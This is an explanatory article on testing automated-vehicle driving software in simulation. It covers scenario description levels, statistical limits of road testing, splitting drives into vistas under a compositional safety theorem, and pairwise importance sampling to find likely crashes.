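# Testing autopilot decisions in simulation by splitting driving scenarios into simpler ones

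## What an autopilot test is, and why scenarios are split up

An autopilot is the software that makes an automated vehicle's driving decisions, such as when to brake and whether to pull out into a gap. The term is broader than Tesla's product of that name. Before a company lets such software carry passengers, it has to find out how the software behaves in traffic, including situations too dangerous to stage on a public road. Much of this testing happens in simulation. The autopilot drives a simulated car through a computer model of the road and other vehicles, and a separate program checks for crashes and broken traffic rules.

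Testing is second best to a proof of safety, which would need a faithful mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, consider such a model practically unattainable because traffic is too complex and some components, such as those for perception, use AI that engineers have to treat as a black box. Since tests can reveal faults but cannot prove there are none, it matters a great deal which tests engineers run and how much they infer from a pass.

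### The parts of a test

The vehicle under test is called the *ego vehicle*. In Li and colleagues' set-up, a *test case generator* sets the starting situation, a *simulator* runs it, and an *oracle* evaluates the result.

The simulator holds a detailed map with the position and speed of every vehicle and the state of every sign and traffic light, and it runs in short cycles. At the start of each cycle, it sends each autopilot a *vista*, the information available to that autopilot about its surroundings. The vista includes the autopilot's own state, the obstacles ahead, any vehicles approaching on a road that joins or crosses its route, and the signals within view. A car behind a building may be on the map but not in the vista. Each autopilot then computes its vehicle's new speed and position for a fixed time step. The simulator collects the results, computes the new state of the whole scene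 and updates the map before the next cycle. With a time step of a tenth of a second, a car at 90 km/h advances 2.5 metres per cycle, and a ten-second manoeuvre takes a hundred cycles.

An autopilot that receives its vista directly does not have to recognise anything in a camera image, so the test evaluates its decisions but not its perception. Perception is one part of the *reality gap*, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and on the road.

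A *test case* is the input to the simulator. It gives the starting positions, speeds and routes, along with the behaviour of the other road users. A *scenario* is the resulting sequence of states of the ego vehicle and everything around it, on a given piece of road. In the notation of *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), q is the state of the ego vehicle and s is the state of the other moving objects. The tester supplies the starting state q₀ and the whole series s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and the autopilot's driving produces q₁ to qₙ. The scenario is both series together.

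The oracle checks that sequence and returns a pass or fail for each property the tester has written down. The obvious property is "no collision"; others cover traffic rules or needless waiting at an empty junction. A pass can mean very little, because a reckless autopilot may pass the same test as a careful one. Li and colleagues give the example of a green light at a distance that lets the ego vehicle drive through without changing its speed.

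A failed test can also mislead. If the generator places the ego vehicle at high speed a few metres from a wall, the crash is unavoidable and not the autopilot's fault. A test case is *realistic* only if at least one safe response exists, given how the vehicle brakes and accelerates.

The tester also has to know the vehicle's *operational design domain*: the roads, weather, speeds and traffic for which developers built the system. Zhang, Tao and colleagues' 2021 review of 86 papers, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, gives the example of a small domain, a particular highway in Stockholm in sunny weather. A snowstorm is outside that domain. An *edge case* is a rare or extreme situation inside the domain, in which the vehicle may fail. Many writers use "corner case" for the same thing.

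### One situation at three levels of detail

People describe traffic in words, but simulators need numbers. To convert the words into numbers systematically, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels of description that the field still uses, in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. The example used here is a cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves into the space in front of the ego vehicle. Its figures are only illustrative.

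| Level | The cut-in at that level |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a straight two-lane motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane, ahead of it. |
| Logical | Ego speed 80–130 km/h; other car's speed 60–120 km/h, and lower than the ego speed; gap when the other car enters the lane 5–60 m; duration of the lane change 2–6 s. |
| Concrete | Ego speed 110 km/h; other car's speed 80 km/h; gap 30 m; lane change 3 s. |

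The functional scenario is for experts who sit down together and ask what could go wrong. The logical scenario turns each phrase into parameters with ranges. It may add conditions that tie parameters together, as "lower than the ego speed" does here, or probabilities for how often each value occurs in real traffic. The concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, and only at this level can a simulator run anything. It becomes a test case once somebody adds the expected behaviour, for instance that the ego vehicle slows down without touching the other car. (The word "scenario" thus does double duty, for a description that exists before the run and for the record that the run leaves behind.)

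When a logical scenario is turned into concrete ones, ranges that look sensible one by one can produce tests that no driver could pass. In the concrete cut-in, the ego vehicle closes in on the other car at 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, with 30 metres of room. If it brakes at once and the other car holds its speed, it needs a deceleration of 8.3² / (2 × 30), or about 1.2 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. But the same logical scenario also includes an ego speed of 130 km/h, another car at 60 km/h and a gap of 5 metres, which would require about 38 m/s², nearly four times what ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road.

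Industry has adopted the scheme too. For example, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), a car manufacturer used a UN regulation to specify logical scenarios for an automated lane keeping system. Some researchers now use four levels. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) add an "abstract" level between the functional and logical ones. An abstract scenario formally states what should happen without specifying how, and their program generates runnable simulations from it.

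### Why driving alone cannot settle the question

Companies test autopilots in simulation, and split scenarios into simpler ones, because road testing alone is impractical. Fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers, so it would take an enormous number of miles to show that an autopilot has few enough of them.

A short calculation makes this precise. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now ask how large p could be before such a clean record became a surprise, say less than 5% likely. The limit is where

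(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*: after n trials with no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Medical researchers use it when a drug trial ends without a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 trials with no failure, the exact bound is 0.994%, close to the rule's 1%.

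*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, uses the same reasoning to reach the best-known figure in the debate. It treats each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An automated fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

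The 275 million miles are enough only if no one dies during the test. With one death, the requirement rises to roughly 435 million miles, by Kalra and Paddock's formula for tests with failures. To measure the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, the fleet has to drive until about 96 people have died. At the death rate of human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

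Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. This is strong evidence about injuries. Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse is 0.01 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. Kalra and Paddock expected this, since injuries are common enough for a few million miles to be informative. Deaths are harder to assess from these data. Waymo's rate works out at about three crashes, but the category combines deaths with serious injuries, so one cannot simply enter the total into the formula. The formula also assumes a fixed failure rate, while a company keeps changing its software. Most important for a tester, these miles came after the decision to carry passengers. Waymo describes them as retrospective validation, and a developer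 with a new autopilot has no such record.

Ordinary driving is also an inefficient way to find faults, because most miles are uneventful. Scenario-based testing skips those miles and starts a few seconds before the difficult moment.

### Why running every combination fails too

Simulated driving tests need no road and injure nobody, but there can be too many scenarios to run them all. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) represents a logical scenario as a list of ranges V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ, one for each parameter. The space to search is their product, V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ, which grows quickly as parameters are added.

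The cut-in has four parameters. Testing ten values for each takes 10⁴ = 10,000 runs, which ten computers could finish in an evening if a run lasts ten seconds. But the road may also curve, and braking depends on the surface. Adding curve radius, lane width, road friction, rainfall, the angle of the sun and the load in the ego vehicle makes ten parameters and 10¹⁰ (ten billion) runs. A thousand simulators working in real time would need more than three years to finish them, for one kind of manoeuvre and one version of the software. Another vehicle adds three more parameters (its position, speed and moment of changing lanes), which multiplies the total by a thousand. Engineers call this growth the *parameter explosion*.

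Ten values per parameter is still a coarse grid. Between 5 and 60 metres, ten evenly spaced gaps lie about six metres apart, at 23.3 and 29.4 metres for instance, so a fault that appears only between 24 and 29 metres would be missed. When Li and colleagues tested four open-source autopilots, they did find malfunctions confined to intervals that random testing would have had trouble hitting. Doubling the number of values to twenty makes the grid finer but raises the number of runs to 20¹⁰, a thousandfold increase, and the tester would learn nothing new from many of them.

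Drawing the values at random avoids the grid, but the rule of three then applies again. After 3,000 random cut-ins without a crash, one can say that fewer than about one in a thousand cut-ins of that mix ends in a crash. That bound is far too loose for a manoeuvre that a fleet meets every day. Neurohr and colleagues also point out that if the draw follows the frequencies of real traffic, unlikely combinations hardly ever come up, though they may be the critical ones.

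Splitting a scenario reduces the number of combinations to test. Suppose the ten parameters fall into two groups of five that have no bearing on each other. Then the tester can run 10⁵ combinations for each group, or 200,000 in all, instead of ten billion. This works only if the groups really are independent. If a fault needs both a wet road and a short gap, and those two parameters are in different groups, neither set of tests will find it. Neurohr and colleagues observe that sorting scenarios into a complete set of classes doesn't reduce the total effort unless there is a sound reason to leave some classes out.

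Engineers have split scenarios in three ways. Splitting by road situation divides a route into stretches such as open road, merges and crossings, each with its own rules, and tests the autopilot on each stretch separately. Splitting by pairs of vehicles breaks a crowded scene into smaller ones in which the ego vehicle deals with only one other road user. Splitting by driving function separately tests how well the system perceives, decides and carries out its decisions. Amersbach and Winner have estimated how many tests this last approach requires.

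## Splitting a drive by road situation and right of way

Of the three ways to split a drive, splitting by road situation has the most theory behind it. Li and colleagues based their 2024 test method on it, cutting a drive wherever the rules that bind the ego vehicle change. This turns a route of any length into a series of situations of a few standard types. Inferring anything about the whole route from these pieces depends on three premises about traffic and a theorem that recombines the pieces.

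### Three premises about traffic

A road network of any size consists of a small number of patterns, each with its own traffic rules. An autopilot that handles one yield-sign junction properly should therefore handle similar junctions properly elsewhere.

Drivers also act only on what they can see, so the traffic of a whole city breaks up into small groups of vehicles that are close enough to see each other. A test needs to contain only one such group.

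Finally, each vehicle is responsible only for the space that the traffic rules give it, a principle Li and colleagues call *rights-based responsibility*. For example, a driver on a main road doesn't plan around every car waiting in a side street, because those cars have to give way. When two routes conflict, one vehicle has priority and the other adapts, so only the first influences the second. They argue that traffic as a whole is then safe if each vehicle drives safely within its own space. The method depends most on this premise, because it lets a tester study one vehicle at a time, but it is also the easiest premise to doubt.

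### What goes into a vista

The simulator sends an autopilot a vista that formalizes these premises. Li and colleagues write the vista as a triple ⟨q_e, q_F, q_A⟩, where q_e is the state of the ego vehicle, q_F lists the obstacles ahead in order of distance, and q_A contains the *arriving vehicles*, at most one for each road that joins or crosses the route. The vista extends as far as the ego vehicle can see along its own route and along each road that meets it.

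A car may be just beyond the limit of view, so Li and colleagues put imaginary vehicles there. One stands at that limit on the ego vehicle's own route, so the autopilot must always be able to stop within the distance it can see. If no real car is visible on a side road, an imaginary one approaches from the limit of view at the full speed limit. For example, if a wall cuts the view to 40 metres on a street with a limit of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the imaginary car will reach the junction in 2.9 seconds. An ego vehicle that needs five seconds to cross has to wait. The scheme needs no separate rules for fog, bends or walls, because they only bring the imaginary vehicles closer.

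### Three kinds of vista and three vehicles

Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of vista by what lies ahead on the route:

- A *road vista* contains no junction. The autopilot only has to obey speed limits and keep clear of whatever is in front.
- In a *merging vista*, the ego vehicle's route joins a road or lane whose traffic has priority.
- In a *crossing vista*, the route passes through a junction that other vehicles can use, with a traffic light or sign to regulate it.

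A lane change counts as a merge because in both cases traffic already in the target lane has priority, the ego vehicle has to find a gap in it, and afterwards they all share one lane. The only difference is that the arriving vehicle comes from behind instead of from the side. Overtaking consists of two merges. The ego vehicle moves out, drives straight until it is far enough past the other vehicle, and moves back in.

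Merging and crossing both have two phases. During *caution*, the ego vehicle approaches ready to stop. Once the way is clear, it switches to *progress* and goes. The distances at which it does this can be calculated from how it brakes and accelerates.

A vista can contain dozens of cars, but few of them affect the decision. If the ego vehicle can stop behind the car ahead, it can also stop before anything beyond that car. On the road it is about to join or cross, the nearest arriving vehicle reaches the merge or crossing first, and once it has passed, the next one becomes the nearest. This leaves three vehicles: the ego vehicle, the nearest arriving vehicle, and the *front vehicle*, which is the next one on the ego vehicle's route beyond the merge or crossing. A road vista needs only two, and so does a junction with traffic lights, because the lights hold back the cross traffic. A lane change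 strictly needs four, because the ego vehicle also has to keep clear of the car ahead in its old lane until it leaves that lane.

There is some evidence that the remaining cars add little. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that DoppelTest, which generates traffic with several autonomous vehicles, had produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect the ego vehicle's driving.

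But an autopilot may respond to cars that shouldn't matter. In the same paper, LMDrive, an autopilot that uses AI from the sensors to the steering, merged ahead of an arriving vehicle 35 metres from the merge. When the testers added another car ten metres behind that vehicle, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Waiting did no harm here, but testers can't learn from a test with three vehicles how a fourth would change the autopilot's decision.

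### A town drive cut into vistas

One example is a short drive through a town with right-hand traffic. The ego vehicle sets off along a one-way street with two lanes, where a parked van blocks the right lane. It passes the van, crosses a junction at a yield sign and then joins a main road at another yield sign.

| Part of the drive | Vista | Arriving vehicle | Vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach the van | Road | None | The van, at speed zero |
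| Move into the left lane | Merging | Next car coming up from behind in the left lane | Next car ahead in the left lane |
| Drive past the van | Road | None | Next car ahead in the left lane |
| Move back into the right lane | Merging | The van, which might pull out | Next car ahead in the right lane |
| Drive to the junction | Road | None | Next car ahead, or the imaginary one at the limit of view |
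| Cross at the yield sign | Crossing | Nearest car on the cross street | Next car beyond the junction |
| Drive to the main road | Road | None | Next car ahead, or the imaginary one |
| Join the main road | Merging | Nearest car on the main road | Next car beyond the merging point |
| Continue | Road | None | Next car ahead, or the imaginary one |

The drive has nine vistas. Five are road vistas, which Li and colleagues don't test because they consider them easier and partly covered by the rest. Two of the other four are lane changes and can share one set of tests, so the tester needs three sets: lane change, crossing at a yield sign and merging at a yield sign.

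Suppose each of the four conflicts has four parameters with ten values each. Testing every combination for the whole drive would take 10¹⁶ runs, while testing the three sets separately would take 30,000. Another drive through the same town would reuse these sets, and a route with traffic lights would add one more.

The example uses a one-way street because on an ordinary two-way street, the ego vehicle would have to pass the van in the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre is one of the most common in towns, but it has no vista of its own. It isn't a merge as defined above, because the ego vehicle and an oncoming car don't end up following each other along the same lane, and it isn't a crossing either.

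### The theorem that joins the pieces

Testing each piece separately is of little use if problems can arise where the pieces meet. For example, a car might cross a junction safely but leave it too fast to stop at the next sign. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, proved a theorem that rules this out under certain conditions. Li and colleagues, who include Sifakis, rely on this theorem and cite the paper as *Safe by Design Autonomous Driving Systems*.

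The theorem covers any number of vehicles on a shared map, each with an autopilot that Bozga and Sifakis specify in full. The autopilot has a separate driving policy for each kind of vista. At every moment, each vehicle has a *free space*, a stretch of its route that starts at its current position. This stretch extends no farther than the sign or light during caution, and no farther than the front vehicle during progress. It is also never longer than the distance the vehicle would need to stop from the speed limit, and a lower speed limit ahead can shorten it further.

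A state of the whole system is *safe* if two conditions hold for every vehicle. First, the vehicle can stop within its free space. Second, if it has begun to cross or merge, the conditions that made this safe still hold, so an arriving vehicle, even one at the speed limit, could stop before the point where the routes meet. According to the theorem, a system that starts in a safe state stays safe, with no collisions or broken traffic rules.

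The proof goes through one time step and then repeats:

1. In a safe state, no two free spaces overlap. On open road, each one ends at the vehicle ahead at the latest. At a merge, the ego vehicle's free space can extend over the merging point only if the arriving vehicle could still stop short of it, and in that case the arriving vehicle's free space ends before the merge.
2. During the step, each vehicle moves only within its own free space, so no two vehicles collide.
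3. No vehicle cuts in so closely that another can no longer stop, because anyone who enters a road has to meet the conditions for progress first.
4. The state at the end of the step is therefore safe too, and the argument starts again from there.

This also explains why a route is safe if each of its pieces is safe. Bozga and Sifakis assume that ordinary road separates each merge or crossing from the next, so every change of policy leads into or out of a road vista. The road policy only requires that the vehicle can stop behind whatever is ahead when the policy starts, and the other policies guarantee this when they end. When the vehicle leaves a road vista because a yield sign comes into view beyond the car ahead, a vehicle that can stop behind that car can also stop at the sign.

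Bozga and Sifakis list four assumptions, which they call mild:

- Merges, crossings and junctions lie far enough apart for a vehicle to have at most one of them in view ahead.
- The limit of view never moves back towards the vehicle, and a vehicle at the entrance to a junction can see all of it.
- Speed-limit signs are well apart, and limits do not rise on the way to a junction.
- The time step is short. With braking at 3.4 m/s² and a lowest speed limit of 5 km/h, it can be at most about 0.2 seconds.

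The model also assumes that perception is perfect, that each vehicle brakes as its autopilot commands, and that the only obstacles are vehicles and traffic signals. Most important, it assumes that every vehicle on the map follows the paper's policies. These include a policy for lane changes, but the proof has no separate case for them. Its cases are merges at yield signs and crossings at yield signs, traffic lights and stop signs. To apply the theorem to the parked van, one has to treat moving out as a merge at a yield sign.

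An ego vehicle can be safe in this sense and never reach its destination. If the wall in the earlier example still blocks the view at the yield line, the imaginary car is always 40 metres away, so the ego vehicle waits there forever, whereas a human driver would edge forward.

### What the theorem means for a tested autopilot

The theorem covers autopilots that follow these particular policies, but companies and researchers test autopilots that do not. For instance, the road policy keeps a gap as long as the full braking distance, as if the car ahead could stop instantly. At 100 km/h with braking at 3.4 m/s², that is about 113 metres, twice the gap a driver leaves under the two-second rule.

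An autopilot that behaves differently might pass the tests for each vista but leave one situation in a state from which it can't handle the next. Li and colleagues say that a rigorous test method must justify the step from vistas to whole routes, and acknowledge that the theorem does so under "certain reasonable assumptions about the autopilot behavior".

In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) measured how much error can arise from combining results for separate road segments. They ran a neural-network driver in simulation 1,000 times on each of four kinds of road (straight, curve, intersection and roundabout). From these runs they estimated how often the driver would meet various requirements on seven longer drives, and compared the estimates with results from 1,000 runs of each whole drive.

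A car that has just left a curve enters an intersection differently from one that a tester places there. The researchers therefore gave more weight to runs whose starting state resembled the state at the end of the previous piece. The resulting estimates were fairly close to the results for whole drives. For the requirement that the car not crawl for more than three time steps in a row, the pieces gave a pass rate of 62.1% on a drive of curve, straight, intersection and straight, compared with 56.7% for the whole drive. The largest error among 28 combinations of drive and requirement was 11.6 percentage points, which the researchers attributed to starting states that did not match well enough.

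These requirements concerned speed and steering, not crashes, so the errors do not apply directly to safety. But an error of five percentage points would be enormous for a crash rate, which has to be far below one drive in twenty.

### Hard cases

Town streets often break the assumption that enough road separates one conflict from the next. For example, the ego vehicle might cross the near side of a dual carriageway at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) and meet a second yield sign in the narrow central gap, eight metres further on. Braking at 3.4 m/s², it needs 8.3² / (2 × 3.4) metres to stop, just over ten, so it can't stop at the second sign even though it could manage either crossing alone. The parked van causes a similar problem if it stands right before the yield sign, because the ego vehicle then has to find a gap in the next lane while already slowing for the junction. A tester can add a new vista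 for each such layout, but each addition reduces the saving from splitting the drive.

Priority can be unclear even where there are signs. At an all-way stop, the vehicle that stopped first goes first. If two vehicles stop at the same instant, both wait forever under Bozga and Sifakis's policy. Bozga and Sifakis exclude this case and suggest resolving it with a fixed ranking of the entrances. Drivers who meet between parked cars on a narrow street have no sign to follow. They decide who goes first with a nod or a flash of the headlights, and a vista doesn't include these signals.

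The imaginary vehicles are placed only where a road leaves the field of view, so they do not account for pedestrians hidden elsewhere, such as a child who steps out from behind the parked van. One could put an imaginary pedestrian beside every parked car, but an autopilot that had to be able to stop for all of them would have to drive very slowly through town. The view can also shrink, contrary to the second assumption in the list. For example, a lorry that pulls up beside the ego vehicle at the yield line may hide half of the main road.

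The assumption that the type of road determines the rules is less reliable at roadworks. Cones may close a lane that the map shows as open, and a worker with a hand-held sign may overrule the traffic light.

Rights-based responsibility fails most plainly when somebody ignores the rules, such as by running a stop sign, but it can also fail when nobody is reckless. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an autonomous vehicle avoids a car that follows a fixed script. When a second autonomous vehicle replaces the scripted car, with the same start and destination, the two collide because each keeps changing its plan in response to the other. This cannot happen in the theorem, where one vehicle always has priority and both follow the specified policies, but real autopilots react to each other. Testing against scripted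 traffic would miss such a crash. The simulator that Li and colleagues built in 2024 could reproduce it between two or three cars, because it can run an autopilot in every vehicle.

### The reply: nominal conditions

Li and colleagues reply to most of these objections that they test *nominal conditions*. Under their 2025 definition, the vehicle has no defects and faces no attack, signs and markings make clear who has priority, there are no temporary construction sites, and everything that moves obeys the traffic rules. If another car runs a stop sign and hits the ego vehicle, they do not count this as a failure of the autopilot.

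They have good reason for the restriction, because tools that let scripted cars misbehave often produce crashes that are not the autopilot's fault. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis that found the scripted vehicles responsible for 151 of 192 accidents generated by one such tool, AV-Fuzzer.

Restricting tests to nominal conditions makes sense for finding faults, but much of safe driving is making up for other people's mistakes, and an autopilot could pass every nominal test without being good at this. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, also by Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), divides test cases into normal, critical and "accidental" ones. Accidental cases deliberately put the vehicle into abnormal situations to find out which of them it can still manage. The vista method produces only critical cases. Nominal conditions are also narrower than the operational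 design domain of a driverless taxi, which includes roadworks and jaywalkers.

The line between obeying the rules and breaking them is not sharp. Suppose the ego vehicle needs 6.5 seconds to clear a junction, and a car is approaching from 100 metres away. At the limit of 50 km/h, that car takes 7.2 seconds to arrive, so the ego vehicle can go. At 60 km/h, it takes 6.0 seconds and arrives while the ego vehicle is still in the way. Many drivers exceed a limit by that much. The method can handle this case if the tester assumes a higher speed for arriving vehicles, but the autopilot then has to let more gaps go by. No such setting covers a driver who runs a stop sign, and someone has to decide how much warning the ego vehicle should get before that case can be tested.

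## Splitting by pairs of vehicles or by driving function

To test an autopilot against drivers who break the rules, a tester first has to decide how they will break them. One solution is to give every kind of mistake a probability and calculate which mistakes lead to a crash. This calculation is feasible for two vehicles but not for five. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) therefore splits a crowded scene into pairs, each made up of the ego vehicle and one other car.

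Splitting by function divides up the driving system and keeps all the traffic in the scenario. This requires looking inside the system, which is difficult when it is a single neural network.

### Calculating backwards from a crash

Corso and colleagues wanted to find many different failures of an autopilot, especially the likely ones. Since crashes are rare in ordinary simulation, they started from crashes and worked out what could have led to them.

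Time advances in small steps. At each step the other car may depart from its normal driving, for instance by braking or switching on its turn signal. Such a departure is called a *disturbance*, x. Its probability, p(x | s), may depend on s, the current state of both vehicles. Everything else in the simulation is deterministic, so s and x together determine the next state, s′.

Now let v(s) be the probability that a drive in state s will end in a collision. It follows three rules:

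- If s is a collision, v(s) = 1.
- If the drive has ended safely in s, v(s) = 0.
- Otherwise, v(s) is the average of v(s′) over all possible disturbances, weighted by their probabilities: v(s) = Σ p(x | s) · v(s′).

A computer can use these rules to fill in a table of all states, beginning with those one step before a crash and working back. This technique is called *dynamic programming*.

Suppose that in some state the other car has a 1% chance of braking hard, which leads to a state where v = 0.5. The other 99% of the time it drives on normally and reaches a state where v = 0.001. Then

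v(s) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599,

or about 0.6%.

The finished table can steer a simulation towards crashes. Instead of drawing each disturbance with its natural probability, the sampler draws it with probability

π(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s).

In the example, the sampler picks hard braking with probability 0.005 / 0.00599, so this rare disturbance now happens about 83% of the time. If two mistakes lead to equally dangerous states and one is ten times as common, the sampler still picks the more common one ten times as often.

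Corso and colleagues prove that with exact values of v, the sampler produces crashes in the same proportions as ordinary simulation would, but without the safe runs. They prove this by multiplying the probabilities of all the steps in a run. Each v in a numerator cancels against the same v in the next denominator, which leaves the natural probability of the run, times v at the end, divided by v at the start. The v at the end is 1 for a run that ends in a crash and 0 for a safe run, so if the values were exact, every run would end in a crash, as long as a crash was possible from its starting state.

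The argument assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state, not on how the vehicles got there. An autopilot that uses stored observations from two seconds ago breaks this assumption unless the state includes those observations, which makes the table much larger.

### Putting the pairs back together

In the experiments, each vehicle had 15 possible positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and a turn signal that was on or off, which makes 15 × 15 × 2 × 2 = 900 states. A pair of vehicles has 900², or 810,000, and a computer can handle a table of that size. Five vehicles have 900⁵, about 590 trillion. With four other cars, Corso and colleagues therefore solved four pairs and estimated the probability of a crash in the whole scene as

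ṽ(s) = w₀(s) · v_base(s) + w₁(s) · v₁(s⁽¹⁾) + … + w₄(s) · v₄(s⁽⁴⁾).

Here vᵢ is the value from the table for the ego vehicle and car i, and s⁽ⁱ⁾ is the part of the state that describes those two vehicles. The weights w sum to 1. A small neural network computes them for each state, so a car about to enter the junction can get more weight than one far down the road. Another small network, trained from scratch, estimates v_base, a value for the whole scene. Both networks train on simulated runs with all five cars.

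The base network handles cases that the pairs get wrong. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest value in it, but danger from several cars adds up. If each of four cars independently had a 1% chance of causing a crash, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. Averaging the pairs gives only 1%, so the base network has to learn the difference.

### The left-turn experiment

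The test scene was a T-junction without traffic lights, where the ego vehicle had to turn left onto a two-lane road. Its autopilot was a short set of rules. It used a standard formula to keep its distance from the car ahead, and before turning, it used the other cars' speeds and turn signals to calculate whether it could get across in time. The other cars followed the same rules, apart from the disturbances.

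In each step of 0.18 seconds, a car drove normally with probability 97.6%. It sped up or slowed down by an extra 1.5 m/s² with probability 1% each, and by an extra 3 m/s² with probability 0.1% each. It could also switch its turn signal on or off, or change whether it would turn, with probability 0.1% each. Corso and colleagues had no traffic data for these probabilities and simply made larger disturbances rarer.

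They compared their method with three others. Plain sampling used the natural probabilities, and uniform sampling made all disturbances equally likely. The cross-entropy method started with the natural probabilities and adjusted them to produce more crashes.

| Method | Two cars: runs with a crash | Two cars: log-likelihood | Five cars: runs with a crash | Five cars: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
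| Plain sampling | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| Uniform sampling | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Dynamic programming, with pairs for five cars | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

The log-likelihood measures how ordinary the disturbances in the crashes were, with values closer to zero meaning more ordinary. The figures appear to be averages per time step, since picking uniformly among the seven options would give −5.27 per step, almost exactly the two-car result. If so, a typical step in the five-car crashes had a natural probability of about 39% with the pairwise method and 0.06% with uniform sampling.

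To collect 100 crashes in simulations with five cars, a tester would need about 91,000 runs with plain sampling but only 450 with the pairwise method. Uniform sampling would need about 3,000, but its crashes would be of little use to a developer because they would involve drivers who switch erratically between odd actions. Under the assumed probabilities, the autopilot crashes in 0.11% of runs. The pairwise method's 22.2% crash rate only measures how well the search works.

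The estimates of v were rough, since exact values would have given a rate close to 100%. The two-car runs reached only 16.7%, even though they involved no recombination. Unless many of the starting positions made a crash impossible, the coarse grid of positions and speeds must have caused much of the shortfall.

In one of the five-car crashes, the last car from the left switched on its turn signal but drove straight. Following its rules, the ego vehicle relied on the signal, started its turn too early and collided with the car. A developer can address this, for instance by making the ego vehicle wait until a signalling car slows down. Tests under nominal conditions would not include this case, because the other driver gives a false signal.

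### Crashes that take more than two vehicles

Four cars with seven options each have 7⁴ = 2,401 possible combinations at every step. Corso and colleagues considered this too many and allowed only one car per step to depart from normal driving, which leaves 4 × 7 = 28 options. A second car can still make its mistake 0.18 seconds later, in the next step, but a car that brakes unexpectedly for two seconds needs a disturbance in eleven steps in a row, during which no other car can do anything unusual. If one car is to brake while another speeds up, they have to take turns, and each completes only half of its manoeuvre. The method can therefore miss crashes in which two drivers make mistakes at once.

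Splitting a scene into pairs can also hide a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out in front of a car from the left, then stops halfway because a car from the right has sped up, and the car from the left hits it. Without the right-hand car, the ego vehicle would have completed its turn, and without the left-hand car, stopping halfway would have done no harm. Both pairs look safe, so nothing directs the sampler towards this crash until the base network has learned about it from runs of the whole scene.

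Cavaleri and colleagues instead look for trouble among several vehicles at once. Their program, EVITA, puts two or more copies of an autopilot on the same road. It counts an *interaction* whenever one of them changes its planned path, probably because of something nearby, such as another vehicle or a traffic light. An evolutionary algorithm varies the starting positions, speeds, destinations and traffic lights, favouring scenarios with many interactions of many kinds and few vehicles.

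On a map of a few streets in Sunnyvale, California, EVITA produced 53 collisions between vehicles driven by Apollo, the open-source autopilot from the Chinese company Baidu. Cavaleri and colleagues sorted them by point of impact, relative speed and angle, and counted 14 kinds. DoppelTest, which searches directly for collisions and broken traffic rules, produced 30 collisions of four kinds.

Cavaleri and colleagues' comparison of EVITA with DoppelTest does not show that pairs are not enough, because it did not include pairwise tests and they do not report how many of the collisions needed a third vehicle. Their example of two autopilots that collide because each reacts to the other involves only two cars, so a pairwise test can reproduce it if an autopilot drives both. Their experiments with another autopilot, FrenetiX, provide better evidence for larger groups. On three motorway maps, most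 of EVITA's scenarios had two to four vehicles, but on two suburban maps many had seven or eight, even though the search favoured fewer vehicles. Cavaleri and colleagues suggest that complex roads need more vehicles to produce a wide range of interactions.

Unlike the pairwise method, EVITA assigns no probabilities, so a developer with 14 kinds of collision can't tell which to expect on the road.

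### What became of the 2020 method

The 2020 method's weak point was its table of states, and Kochenderfer's group at Stanford has since developed methods that don't need one. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) say that earlier work with dynamic programming was limited to small state spaces. Their method uses a neural network to propose the next disturbance from the current state, so it doesn't have to divide positions and speeds into a grid or the scene into pairs of vehicles.

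In one test, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and about 6 runs in 100,000 end in a collision. With 50,000 runs, plain sampling should produce about three collisions, and its estimates of the collision rate were off by 28% on average, compared with 9% for the new method.

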